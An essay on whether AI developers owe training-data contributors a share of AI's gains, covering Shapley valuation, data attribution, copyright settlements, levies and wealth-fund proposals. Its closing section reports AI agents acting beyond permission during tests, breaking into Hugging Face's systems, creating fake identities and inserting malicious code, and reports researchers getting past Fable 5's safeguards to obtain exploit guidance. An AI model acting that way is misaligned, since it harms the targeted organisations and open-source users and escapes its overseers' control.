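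Copyright protects particular works, not authors' incomes, but fairness can also take account of how a competitor learned. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training, partly because AI systems can process so much work and may displace the people who made it. An apprentice also learns from people she will later compete with, but she learns slowly, often works for her teacher in the meantime, and may train apprentices of her own. Human learning is free partly because learners tend to become contributors. A developer that keeps its model closed and bans others from learning from its output does not take part in that exchange.

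The philosopher James McIntyre looks for a difference between human learning and AI training that doesn't depend on markets. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, sets out the two arguments in McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). The first supposes that creators have a strong right over their work, rather like a patent, which would let them forbid others to learn from it. This right normally gives way to people's freedom of thought, but an AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right. McIntyre himself ends up doubting that creators have so strong a right. Another difficulty is that the developer's researchers are people, and they could say that training a model is how they pursue their own thinking.

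McIntyre prefers his second argument, which compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery may let visitors look at a painting but forbid them to photograph it. Similarly, a website's owner may admit human readers but ban the software that collects training data. The ban doesn't restrict human learning, because it covers a copying technology and not what anyone does with an idea. The argument explains well why a developer shouldn't ignore a site's instructions to crawlers.

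Bozenhard objects that the right belongs to the site's owner, who often isn't the artist. McIntyre thinks artists can negotiate with owners, but few have the influence to do so. Meta trains its own models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and an illustrator who leaves in protest loses her audience. The gallery argument also doesn't help with pages that developers copied before anyone objected, and it doesn't show that anyone must share profits.

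Bozenhard's alternative is *inspirational responsibility*, the responsibility that creators have for how they use each other's work. People can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer, blame a plagiarist, and ask either to explain himself. They can't hold an AI model responsible in this way, because it isn't a person. Since creative communities depend on holding people responsible for giving credit and being original, Bozenhard thinks this difference could justify restricting AI training while leaving human learning free.

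Bozenhard is right that a model can't answer for what it borrows, but neither can a photocopier, and we usually hold its user responsible. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture in a living artist's style can explain why, and the company can explain its choice of training data. Bozenhard considers the company's responsibility but replies that responsibility may then be spread over too many people. That makes blame harder to assign, but people are still responsible. His argument supports requiring developers to give credit and keep records of their sources better than it supports stopping them from training. He admits that he has not yet worked out what property right would follow.

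Of the three proposed differences, competition gives the best reason to think developers owe payment, though only to people whose work the model replaces. Responsibility supports a duty to give credit, while scale mainly makes the other problems worse.

### Do people owe AI their data?

The principle of fair play can also create duties for the public. People who benefit from AI benefit from data that others supplied, so perhaps they should supply their own. The Regulatory Review's *A New Paradigm for Fueling AI for the Public Good* (2025) describes a future in which people donate personal data as they now donate blood, to help researchers and innovators meet public needs.

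*A Moral Duty to Share Data?* (2019) tests a stronger version, in which sharing data is an ethical duty like getting vaccinated. But one person's data makes almost no difference to a model, so she seems free to keep it private. Defenders of a duty to vaccinate have answered a similar objection with an example about people dying of thirst. If a hundred donors each pour a litre of water into one tank, ninety-nine litres would probably do as well, but if each litre goes to a particular person, a donor who withholds hers lets someone die. Vaccination resembles the second case, because one unvaccinated person may infect another.

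Training data usually resembles the tank, though there are exceptions, such as scans from a patient with a very rare disease, which might be among the few that exist. A group can also have a duty to produce something valuable, and asking everyone to contribute may be the fairest way to divide the work even if no single contribution is essential. But that argument holds only if a large benefit depends on mass data collection and the burden on each person is small. The 2019 essay concluded that there was probably no such duty yet, because the benefit was doubtful. That doubt is much weaker now that AI is far more useful. The burden remains, since medical records that help to train a diagnostic model could also help an insurer to refuse someone cover.

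It also matters who would receive the data. Blood donors give to patients, and many would reconsider if a company sold their blood for as much as it could. Fair play creates duties to fellow members of a joint enterprise, and an AI company's customers aren't members of one. If they pay for the service, they owe nothing more, and if it is free, Nozick's example shows that the company can't later demand a return they didn't agree to. A patient therefore has a much better reason to give her scans to a public project that will share its results than to a company that will keep its model closed.

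## How much of a model's value comes from its training data?

If developers owe contributors something, an obvious way to set the amount is to pay them the share of a model's value that comes from its training data. Nobody has managed to measure that share, and the attempts so far suggest that there may be no single correct figure.

### What it would cost to write the data again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have spent if they had hired people to write their training text from scratch. They assumed writers produce 30 words a minute, which is fairly slow for typing but leaves almost no time for thinking. They set the wage at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. On these assumptions, a 70,000-word novel would take 39 hours and cost $150, and a trillion words would cost about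 $2.1 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel chose both assumptions to keep the estimate low. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing a copy. They also acknowledge in a footnote that their own paper took longer to write than the roughly two hours implied by a rate of 30 words a minute.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the estimated cost of the training text with the cost of the chips, electricity and, for some models, staff used in training. The text would have cost more than the training for every model, typically 10 to 1,000 times more. It would have cost 300 times more for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times more for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Many recent datasets would have cost over $10 billion. Of ten companies they checked,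 eight would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue, including three that would have owed more than all of it. They conclude that paying the writers should be the most expensive part of making a model.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because the cost of replacing something isn't the same as the value it adds. The method assigns the same price to a page of spam as to a page of physics. The ratios also double if a developer halves its training costs, even though the text is no more useful.

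No developer would pay these sums, either, because it could use less text instead. Kandpal and Raffel themselves cite research showing that a developer can repeat the same data four times in training with little loss of quality, and that public domain and freely licensed collections already hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words. A developer would pay no more for other text than it would lose by relying on repetition and these collections. Ten developers can also train on the same web page, so charging each of them the full cost of writing it would pay the writer ten times for one piece of work.

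The estimate does show that the text was cheap for developers only because other people had borne the cost of producing it. Market prices give a different measure. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books and $60 million a year from Google for Reddit's posts. But a price depends on the seller's ability to refuse a deal as well as on how useful the data are. Of 24 major deals the paper examines, only seven paid the people who made the material.

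### Three ways to divide joint value

Suppose a developer trains a model on books and articles by group A and forum posts by group B. The model is worth $100 million with both groups' text, $80 million with only A's and $50 million with only B's. Without the developer, or without any text, the value is zero.

One way to divide the $100 million is to give each party the amount that would be lost if it left. Losing A would cost $50 million, losing B $20 million, and losing the developer the whole $100 million. These claims total $170 million, which is more than there is to divide. When the groups' material overlaps, the method can instead give them too little. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, point out that if two owners hold nearly identical data, removing either one changes almost nothing. Each would then get almost nothing,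 even if the model would be useless without at least one of them.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids both problems. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. A party's share is its average credit over every possible order of arrival. For party *i* among *n* parties, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

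Here S is a group of parties that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of parties in it, and v(S) is what that group can produce without anyone else. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. The second bracket is what *i* adds by joining S, and the first is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. With three parties there are six orders (amounts in millions of dollars):

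| Order of arrival | Developer adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, developer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, developer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, developer, B | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, developer, A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Developer, A, B | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Developer, B, A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | **55** | **30** | **15** |

The shares now add up to $100 million. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always distributes the whole total, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and lets the shares from two separate projects be added together.

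Wang and colleagues tried the method on image and text generators. They measured value by how likely a model trained on only some of the sources would be to produce the same output. When they trained an image generator on Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, the largest share of a picture went to the painter whose style it resembled. But this doesn't measure how much money each source brought in, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what a model trained on half the sources would have earned. The calculation also needs a model for every combination of sources, which means 32 models for five sources and over a billion for thirty. There are shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) adds that outside researchers have no access to the data and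 training of large models.

The third method is a flat rate, under which every developer above a certain size pays a fixed percentage of its revenue or profit. This doesn't measure contributions, which is a drawback if the aim is to reward them accurately, but it is the only one of the three methods that a tax office could apply next year. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a model's use of creative work is harder to quantify than its use of energy or water.

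### Why one share is tiny and the total is large

At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, forty restaurant reviews of a hundred words each would cost $8.56 to replace, and no user would notice if a developer left them out. If the developer left out everyone's text, though, there would be no model. Similarly, a single vote hardly ever changes the result of an election, which all the votes together decide. Adding up the losses from removing each person's text alone therefore gives a total near zero, however much the contributors matter together.

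The Shapley value only partly solves this problem. Suppose a million people contribute equally, and the model's value rises steadily until a tenth of them have joined, after which more text adds nothing. In nine out of ten possible joining orders, the developer joins after that point and is credited with the model's whole value. Its average share is about 95%, which leaves 5% for the million contributors. But if the contributors negotiate as one body, there are only two parties, neither can create any value without the other, and each gets half.

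The text and the model are the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues recognise that owners might merge or split their data to get more. The parties on the developer's side can also merge or split. If the chip manufacturer, the engineers and the investors count as three separate indispensable parties, the united contributors' share drops from a half to a quarter.

The Shapley value gives an exact answer only after someone has decided who the parties are. Treating all contributors as one party gives them a large share, but it assumes that the shared record is a collective work. That assumption is the second premise of the argument for sharing, so the Shapley value can't prove it.

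### How well can anyone trace an answer to its sources?

To pay people according to their influence on a model's answers, a developer would need to know which documents shaped which answers, a problem called *data attribution*. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but retraining a large model for each document is far too expensive, so researchers use approximations. Some compare how training on the document and training on the answer would each change the model's weights, and credit the document if both would move the weights in a similar direction. Others look for documents with wording similar to the answer's.

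*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied the first approach to a model with 8 billion weights and its entire training set of 365 million passages. Its method was the best of those tested at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Some influential passages only made the model more likely to produce certain names or types of answer. The designers of a payment scheme would therefore have to choose between paying the person who published a fact and paying the person whose text made the model more likely to state it, although the two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models.

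Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a small model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when fifty did. This was mainly because such methods average over a whole document, although only a few words in it carry the fact. By counting only the highest-scoring words and changing how they calculated the scores, the researchers improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points on average, and some results were nearly perfect. They still advise caution in using such methods to assign credit. Their test involved one-word answers, and thousands of documents may state a well-known fact.

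Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models and found little agreement between methods of different types, so two honest auditors could send the same royalty to different people. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "still largely unsolved" and notes that commercial developers don't disclose their training data. A law could require disclosure, but even perfect tracing would only show which documents influenced an answer. Someone would still have to put a price on that influence.

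### Does the value come from the processing?

A developer could argue that a model's value must come from computing power, engineering and the long search for methods that work, because anyone can download Common Crawl for free, yet only a few companies have built frontier models. The developer could add that manufacturers make computer chips from sand, and nobody thinks the owners of sandpits deserve a share of the chip industry's profits.

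This is a good explanation of why one developer earns more than another that has the same text. It doesn't show that the text contributes little, since every developer depends on it. In the example with two groups, the developer does all the work of turning the documents into a product, but it gets only $55 million of the $100 million because it could have made nothing without them.

Sand is also a poor comparison for text, which people had to write. A mathematician who publishes a proof has already discarded the failed attempts, and Wikipedia's editors have already removed many errors. Much of the searching and sorting was therefore done before the developer used the data, just as the San had already found out which plant suppresses hunger. The objection is stronger for by-products such as clicks, from which a developer can learn very little until it has combined and analysed millions of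 them.

Market rewards don't measure how much training data contributes to a model's value, because they go to whatever is scarce. Text and chips are both indispensable, but developers could copy most of the text for free and had to pay for the chips. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) says the company's computing bill wiped out its profit. Computing suppliers were able to charge for their contribution, so the bill doesn't show that they contributed the most.

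Oderinwale and Kazlauskas want economists to treat data as a separate input to production, alongside capital, labour and technology. They don't propose a formula for how the inputs combine, because nobody yet knows how far computing power can replace data. Measuring that would show what a little more text is worth to a developer that already has trillions of words, but not how to divide a model's value between data and computing power when it needs both.

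### When models learn less from public text

Developers now rely more on other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, which a model generates, and on work they commission from experts. These methods affect the contribution claim in different ways.

Synthetic data weakens the claim least. The model that generated the data usually learned from the shared record, so contributors still helped make the new model, though less directly. If using synthetic data ended the claim, a developer could escape it by training one model on the web, having it write a new dataset, and training its product on that. But developers also add something when they check and filter what the first model wrote. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data can replace some human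 data but not its full variety.

Experts who write training material for pay also contribute, but they agreed to the terms and received a fee, so they have no further claim unless those terms were unfair. The more of a model's value comes from their work, the less remains for unpaid contributors to claim. AI developers evidently can pay for data when they cannot copy it. Mercor, which recruits such experts for them, had annual revenue of about $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

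Reinforcement learning is the most serious challenge to the idea that a model's value comes from its training data. When a model learns to program by writing code and running tests on it, it learns from the test results and may find a solution that nobody has published. But it can only start learning this way because it has already learned programming from people's code. As long as developers need that starting point, the human record remains indispensable, even if it explains less and less of each improvement.

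A percentage that is fair now could therefore be too high in ten years. CBD decision 16/2 at least allows for change by providing for governments to review the Cali Fund's rates periodically.

### What the Cali rates would raise

Governments suggested rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue for large companies that use genetic sequence data. These rates indicate how large a flat rate might be, though they don't measure what anyone contributed to a chatbot. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue and $5 billion in profit would owe $50 million a year at either rate, or roughly 0.6 cents for each of about 8.3 billion people.

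If the same developer makes a loss, it still owes $50 million under the revenue rate but nothing under the profit rate. The choice of rate matters because leading developers do make losses. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 but continued to make losses (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026).

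| Developer and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, good year | $50 billion | $5 billion profit | $50 million | $50 million |
| Imagined, bad year | $50 billion | $5 billion loss | $50 million | $0 |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $23.3 billion loss | $17 million | $0 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $21 billion loss | $13.1 million | $0 |

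Anthropic's payment for the quarter would be about a fifth of a cent per person. Over the first nine months of 2026, the company would have owed $33.2 million on its revenue and nothing on its profit.

Losses also depend heavily on accounting. Anthropic's nine-month loss of $104 billion includes a $94 billion adjustment related to financing agreements. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at $38.5 billion instead of $21 billion, probably because the two figures leave out different items. Revenue is harder to dispute, so it is the better basis for a levy on companies like these.

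A higher rate wouldn't make the individual payments large. Each person would get 27 cents if the imagined developer gave away 45% of its profit, the two groups' combined share in the Shapley example, and 60 cents if it gave away all its profit. The money would do more if it were pooled. Even the $50 million is about eight times what countries have reported receiving in an average year under the Nagoya Protocol.

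## What forms of sharing have been proposed for AI?

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI range from about $3,000 for a pirated book to half the stock of America's largest AI companies. They rest on different reasons. If a proposal would still make sense for a company that had made all its own training data, it doesn't depend on the claim that people are owed something for contributing to that data. Text generated by a model that learned from the web doesn't count as data the company made itself.

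### Payments to copyright holders

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers 482,460 books, or about $3,000 per book before costs. Authors and publishers divide each book's payment according to their contracts or a default split. By April, people had claimed payment for 91.3% of the books. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

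A book qualified for the settlement only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and generally before Anthropic downloaded it. Two Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen eligibility. The court refused, but owners of excluded books can still sue.

The settlement pays for piracy, not training, because an earlier judge in the case had held that companies may train on books they buy legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that no part of either pirate library was used to train any model it released commercially. If so, the settlement pays authors for books that contributed nothing to those models, while an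 author whose book a company bought and trained on gets only her usual royalty on one copy. The amount is also unrelated to what the books were worth to a model. The court compared it with the $750 minimum that American law normally sets for an infringed work. The settlement fails the self-made-data test because a company that made all its own data would have pirated nothing and so would owe nothing.

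Two other proposals would have AI developers pay copyright holders for training itself. The "learnright" would give copyright holders an exclusive right to license their work for AI training, so they could refuse or set a price. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a mandatory licence instead. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, copyright holders couldn't refuse, and a central body would collect a royalty at a rate the government sets.

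The learnright would mostly help publishers and famous authors, who have bargaining power. India's licence would be better for a little-known poet, because she wouldn't have to negotiate, but worse for a novelist who wants to keep her work out of models. Neither would do much for people who answer questions on forums. They usually own the copyright in their answers, but they are unlikely to fill in a form to collect a fraction of a cent. Both proposals fail the test because they charge for the use of other people's work.

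### A public trust for training data

Most contributors have no way to withhold their text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed giving that power to a public body. A national trust in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, would collect data from the web and hold the human ratings that developers use to refine their models. Commercial developers would license this data instead of collecting their own. The trust would check that they had used no other data and negotiate a percentage of their revenue.

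The money would go to national funds. For example, a company that trained an image generator on artists' pictures might pay into a fund that gives artists grants to keep working. The funds would support more kinds of people as models took over their work. Chan and colleagues prefer this to a windfall tax, which would raise nothing until AI had transformed the economy, even though developers were already earning revenue in 2023.

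Chan and colleagues give several reasons for the trust. One is that other people did the work of producing the text, so developers haven't earned all the money they make from it. They also cite the concentration of power in a few companies, damage to the sites that models learn from, and unemployment. They point out that AI threatens jobs even when developers pay for their data, since programmers hired to improve a coding model may be training their own replacements. Concern about unemployment would therefore apply even if a developer made all its own training data.

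The trust itself doesn't pass, because its bargaining power comes from controlling data that developers need. A company that made its own data could ignore the trust, even if its model put a million people out of work. Chan and colleagues list model-generated data among the threats to their plan, and that threat has grown as developers have come to rely more on such data. Developers also already have copies of the web. The trust would therefore need a law forbidding developers to train on data from any other source, and a government that could pass and enforce that law could tax the companies directly.

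A levy is simpler, because the government takes a percentage of AI revenue without handling any data. Chan and colleagues cite Canada's levy on cassettes and CDs, which pays Canadian artists without anyone having to find out who copied which song. An AI levy passes the test if the money supports people who have lost their jobs, but not if it is meant to pay writers for the use of their work.

### Senator Sanders's bill

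Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. Like his article, the bill relies heavily on the argument from contribution, and one of its findings calls AI itself a public resource.

The tax works by dilution. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the government, which would then own half the company. Existing investors would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including to pay its staff, it would have to give the government a matching number, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax.

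The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business first. A chip manufacturer could therefore owe half its stock even if it had never trained a model on anyone's writing. That is hard to justify as repayment to contributors, but it makes sense if the aim is to tax unearned profit anywhere in the AI industry.

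The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion if it started with the $7 trillion that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates. But payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money. If the companies' value fell, payouts would fall too because the fund would own half of them, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses.

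Power explains the 50% stake better than contribution does. An owner with half the votes can block any decision that needs a majority, whereas nobody knows how much of a model's value comes from the shared record. The seven commissioners who manage the fund would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit. None of the goals concerns contributors, and all of them would make just as much sense for a company that had made its own data. Much of the bill therefore passes the test, although its opening argument fails it.

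Sanders compares the shared record to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that those governments already owned or controlled the oil. The objection is a good one, since the US government doesn't own the world's writing. The public may have some other claim to the companies' wealth, but the comparison with oil can't establish it.

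DeHaven also worries that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while owning part of them. This is the more serious problem if the aim is to control the companies' power, because a government that pays voters out of AI dividends has a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the companies may be interested in public ownership partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would put an independent commission in charge and bar it from using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress would still decide how to spend the payouts.

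The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 if it hasn't passed. The general idea has wider support. Fortune reports that President Trump has also proposed a government stake in AI companies, without giving its size or purpose.

### What the companies propose

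On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund of its own. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. At a value of $1 trillion, which Zuckerman thinks possible, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion, 33 times the settlement with the authors.

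The fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic presents it as a way to pursue its mission, and its main example of a problem the fund could address is the effect of AI on workers. Neither reason depends on the training data, so the fund passes the self-made-data test, but it gives contributors no claim to the money. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that the company hadn't yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive support. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, the fund and earlier pledges total about 20% of its shares, including the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth. That is generous by the standards of big companies, but because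 these are gifts, the givers choose who receives them.

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which governments would have to create. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. Noema says the reason for the fund is that income will move from workers to the people who own the machines. OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and taxes on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder.

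This argument also passes the test, because it is about lost wages, not training data. But OpenAI isn't bound to act on the ideas, which its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "early and exploratory" and offers as a starting point for discussion. The clearest commitment on that page is to fund other people's work on the ideas, through grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

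### The right to share in science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". This is a reason for access that doesn't depend on having contributed anything. It would also apply to a model trained only on data its developer made, since that model would be just as much a scientific advance.

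The second half of Article 27 protects authors' moral and material interests in their work, so a novelist who wants payment can cite the same article as a reader who wants access. A government could respect both claims by letting authors charge developers and paying for poor people to use the models.

The right is mainly a claim against governments. The Declaration isn't a treaty, but a later covenant on economic, social and cultural rights includes the same right and binds more than 170 countries. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Member countries must fulfil the right gradually, as far as their resources allow. A government might do so by providing a good medical chatbot in public clinics, even if its citizens never got to use the most advanced model. The right therefore supports access to useful AI much more clearly than access to any one company's product, and it doesn't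 determine who should pay.

### Do free services and open models already repay the debt?

Developers already offer free chatbots, which reach far more contributors than a copyright settlement does. Anthropic lists discounts for charities and scientific institutions among the ways it pursues its mission.

A company can withdraw a free service at any time. It can also lower the daily limit, add advertisements, or reserve its best model for subscribers, and users have no grounds for complaint. A free service would do more to settle a debt if the company had to keep providing it. Flu vaccine manufacturers signed contracts that reserve part of their future production for the WHO. Similarly, an AI developer could promise a fixed share of its computing capacity for free use over ten years, and agree to standards for languages that its models handle badly.

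Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse, because people can keep their copies. But in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an open licence as real access. Digital public goods are open software, data and other digital materials that meet certain safeguards and support the UN's development goals. An alliance of governments and organisations certifies them. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that the alliance has not yet recognised any AI system under its standard. He explains that a model can be free to download and still be useless to most people, because they lack the data, computers and expertise needed to run it.

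Some open models may benefit the public despite the lack of certified systems. Work to adapt the standard to AI is still under way, and the standard requires more than openness. The Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, adds that complete openness could make misuse easier and so conflict with the aim of doing no harm. Marwala's point still counts against developers who think that releasing the weights is enough.

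If one company publishes its model's weights and another keeps its model closed, the second company's customers may benefit from the competition, but the second company hasn't given anything back. Good open-weight models are therefore no defence for developers that don't release their own.

### A worldwide record and national funds

The shared record comes from all over the world, yet most of the proposed money would stay in one country.

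| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | How much | Justified if the data were self-made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz settlement | Anthropic | Owners of books registered in the US | About $3,000 a book | No |
| Learnright | Developers | Copyright holders | A negotiated price | No |
| India's licence | Developers | Copyright holders | A royalty at a rate set by government | No |
| Public data trust | Commercial developers | National funds | A negotiated share of revenue | The reasons partly, the trust no |
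| Sanders bill | AI, chip, data-centre and robotics companies | People in the US | Half their stock | Partly |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | Undisclosed | 5% of its shares, possibly more | Yes |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Open to discussion | Every citizen | Open to discussion | Yes |
| Right to science | Governments | Everyone | Access, as far as resources allow | Yes |

The mismatch between who contributed and who would be paid is worst for the Sanders bill, because its findings cite the knowledge of all humanity. Zuckerman's summary of Sanders's reasoning credits "the nation's (and world's) creators". Yet Americans would qualify for the payout at birth, and a Kenyan who has edited Wikipedia for fifteen years would get nothing. Shared among the world's 8.3 billion people, the yearly payout of $350 billion would come to about $42 each, instead of just over $1,000 for each person in the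 United States.

Some of the other reasons for sharing give a little more support to sharing within one country. A government has special duties to its own citizens, and it can more easily find and help workers who lose their jobs at home. But AI made by American companies can also replace a translator in Manila, who has no vote in the United States and whose government can't tax the companies' shares. Concentrated power is also a worldwide problem. An American commission with seats on the companies' boards would give Americans a say and leave everyone else depending on its goodwill. OpenAI's phrase "every citizen" could even exclude immigrants who live and work in the country with the fund.

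Sanders could keep most of his bill and still share the money with everyone whose contribution he cites to justify it. Congress would have to decide how much of the stake is justified by the shared record and how much by concerns about jobs and power, then spend the first part worldwide. If the shared record justified a fifth of the fund, $70 billion a year would go to a worldwide pool. That is nearly 12,000 times what countries have reported receiving in an average year under the Nagoya Protocol. Any division would be somewhat arbitrary, and American voters might reject it. But if Congress sends nothing abroad, it should stop citing humanity's contribution as a reason for the tax.

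Other governments can act without waiting for Congress, by taxing what AI companies sell within their borders or by charging royalties, as India's committee proposed. This works well for a country with hundreds of millions of potential customers, but much less well for a small, poor one that a developer could stop serving. A pooled international fund would help small, poor countries more. The Cali Fund is one possible model, though its low receipts so far are a reason not to make payments voluntary.

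Countries can also share resources other than money. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a plan for giving public-interest projects access to computing power, both to adapt models and to run them. They also recommend support for training data in local languages and for local experts who can test whether a model works. For example, a hospital in Malawi could run an open model on shared computers, and a local expert could check its medical advice in Chichewa before a nurse relied on it. These recommendations are based on need, so they would apply equally to a model trained on data its developer had created. They would also benefit poor countries for longer than free accounts would, because people trained to test one model could test later ones.

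Anthropic's fund could pay people in other countries without a new treaty or tax, because the announced plan does not limit its spending to the United States. Anthropic will decide whether to do so.

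## When do safety risks outweigh a claim to access?

Access to a frontier model might help someone break into a hospital's computers, a risk that payments from a wealth fund don't carry. People who ask for access therefore have to show that the reasons against giving it don't outweigh their claim. Whether they can depends on how dangerous the model is and what kind of access they want.

### The case for restricting access

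The most frightening misuse of AI is making a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make one. This doesn't show that the models would help, and a novice would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in one. Trained scientists have both, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus. Nobody knows how large the risk from novices is, but an epidemic could kill so many people that even a small increase in its probability is a strong reason for caution.

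The evidence on computer attacks is firmer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

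A model's danger depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has more protections. They got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that they could do the same tasks. Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down, but if its tests were sound, blocking that method protected hardly anyone. Blocking access to Mythos 5's full abilities could still protect a great many people.

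Models can also do damage that no user asked for. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks developers can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but can't yet ensure that a model will do what they intend.

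In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The story relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some of them think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

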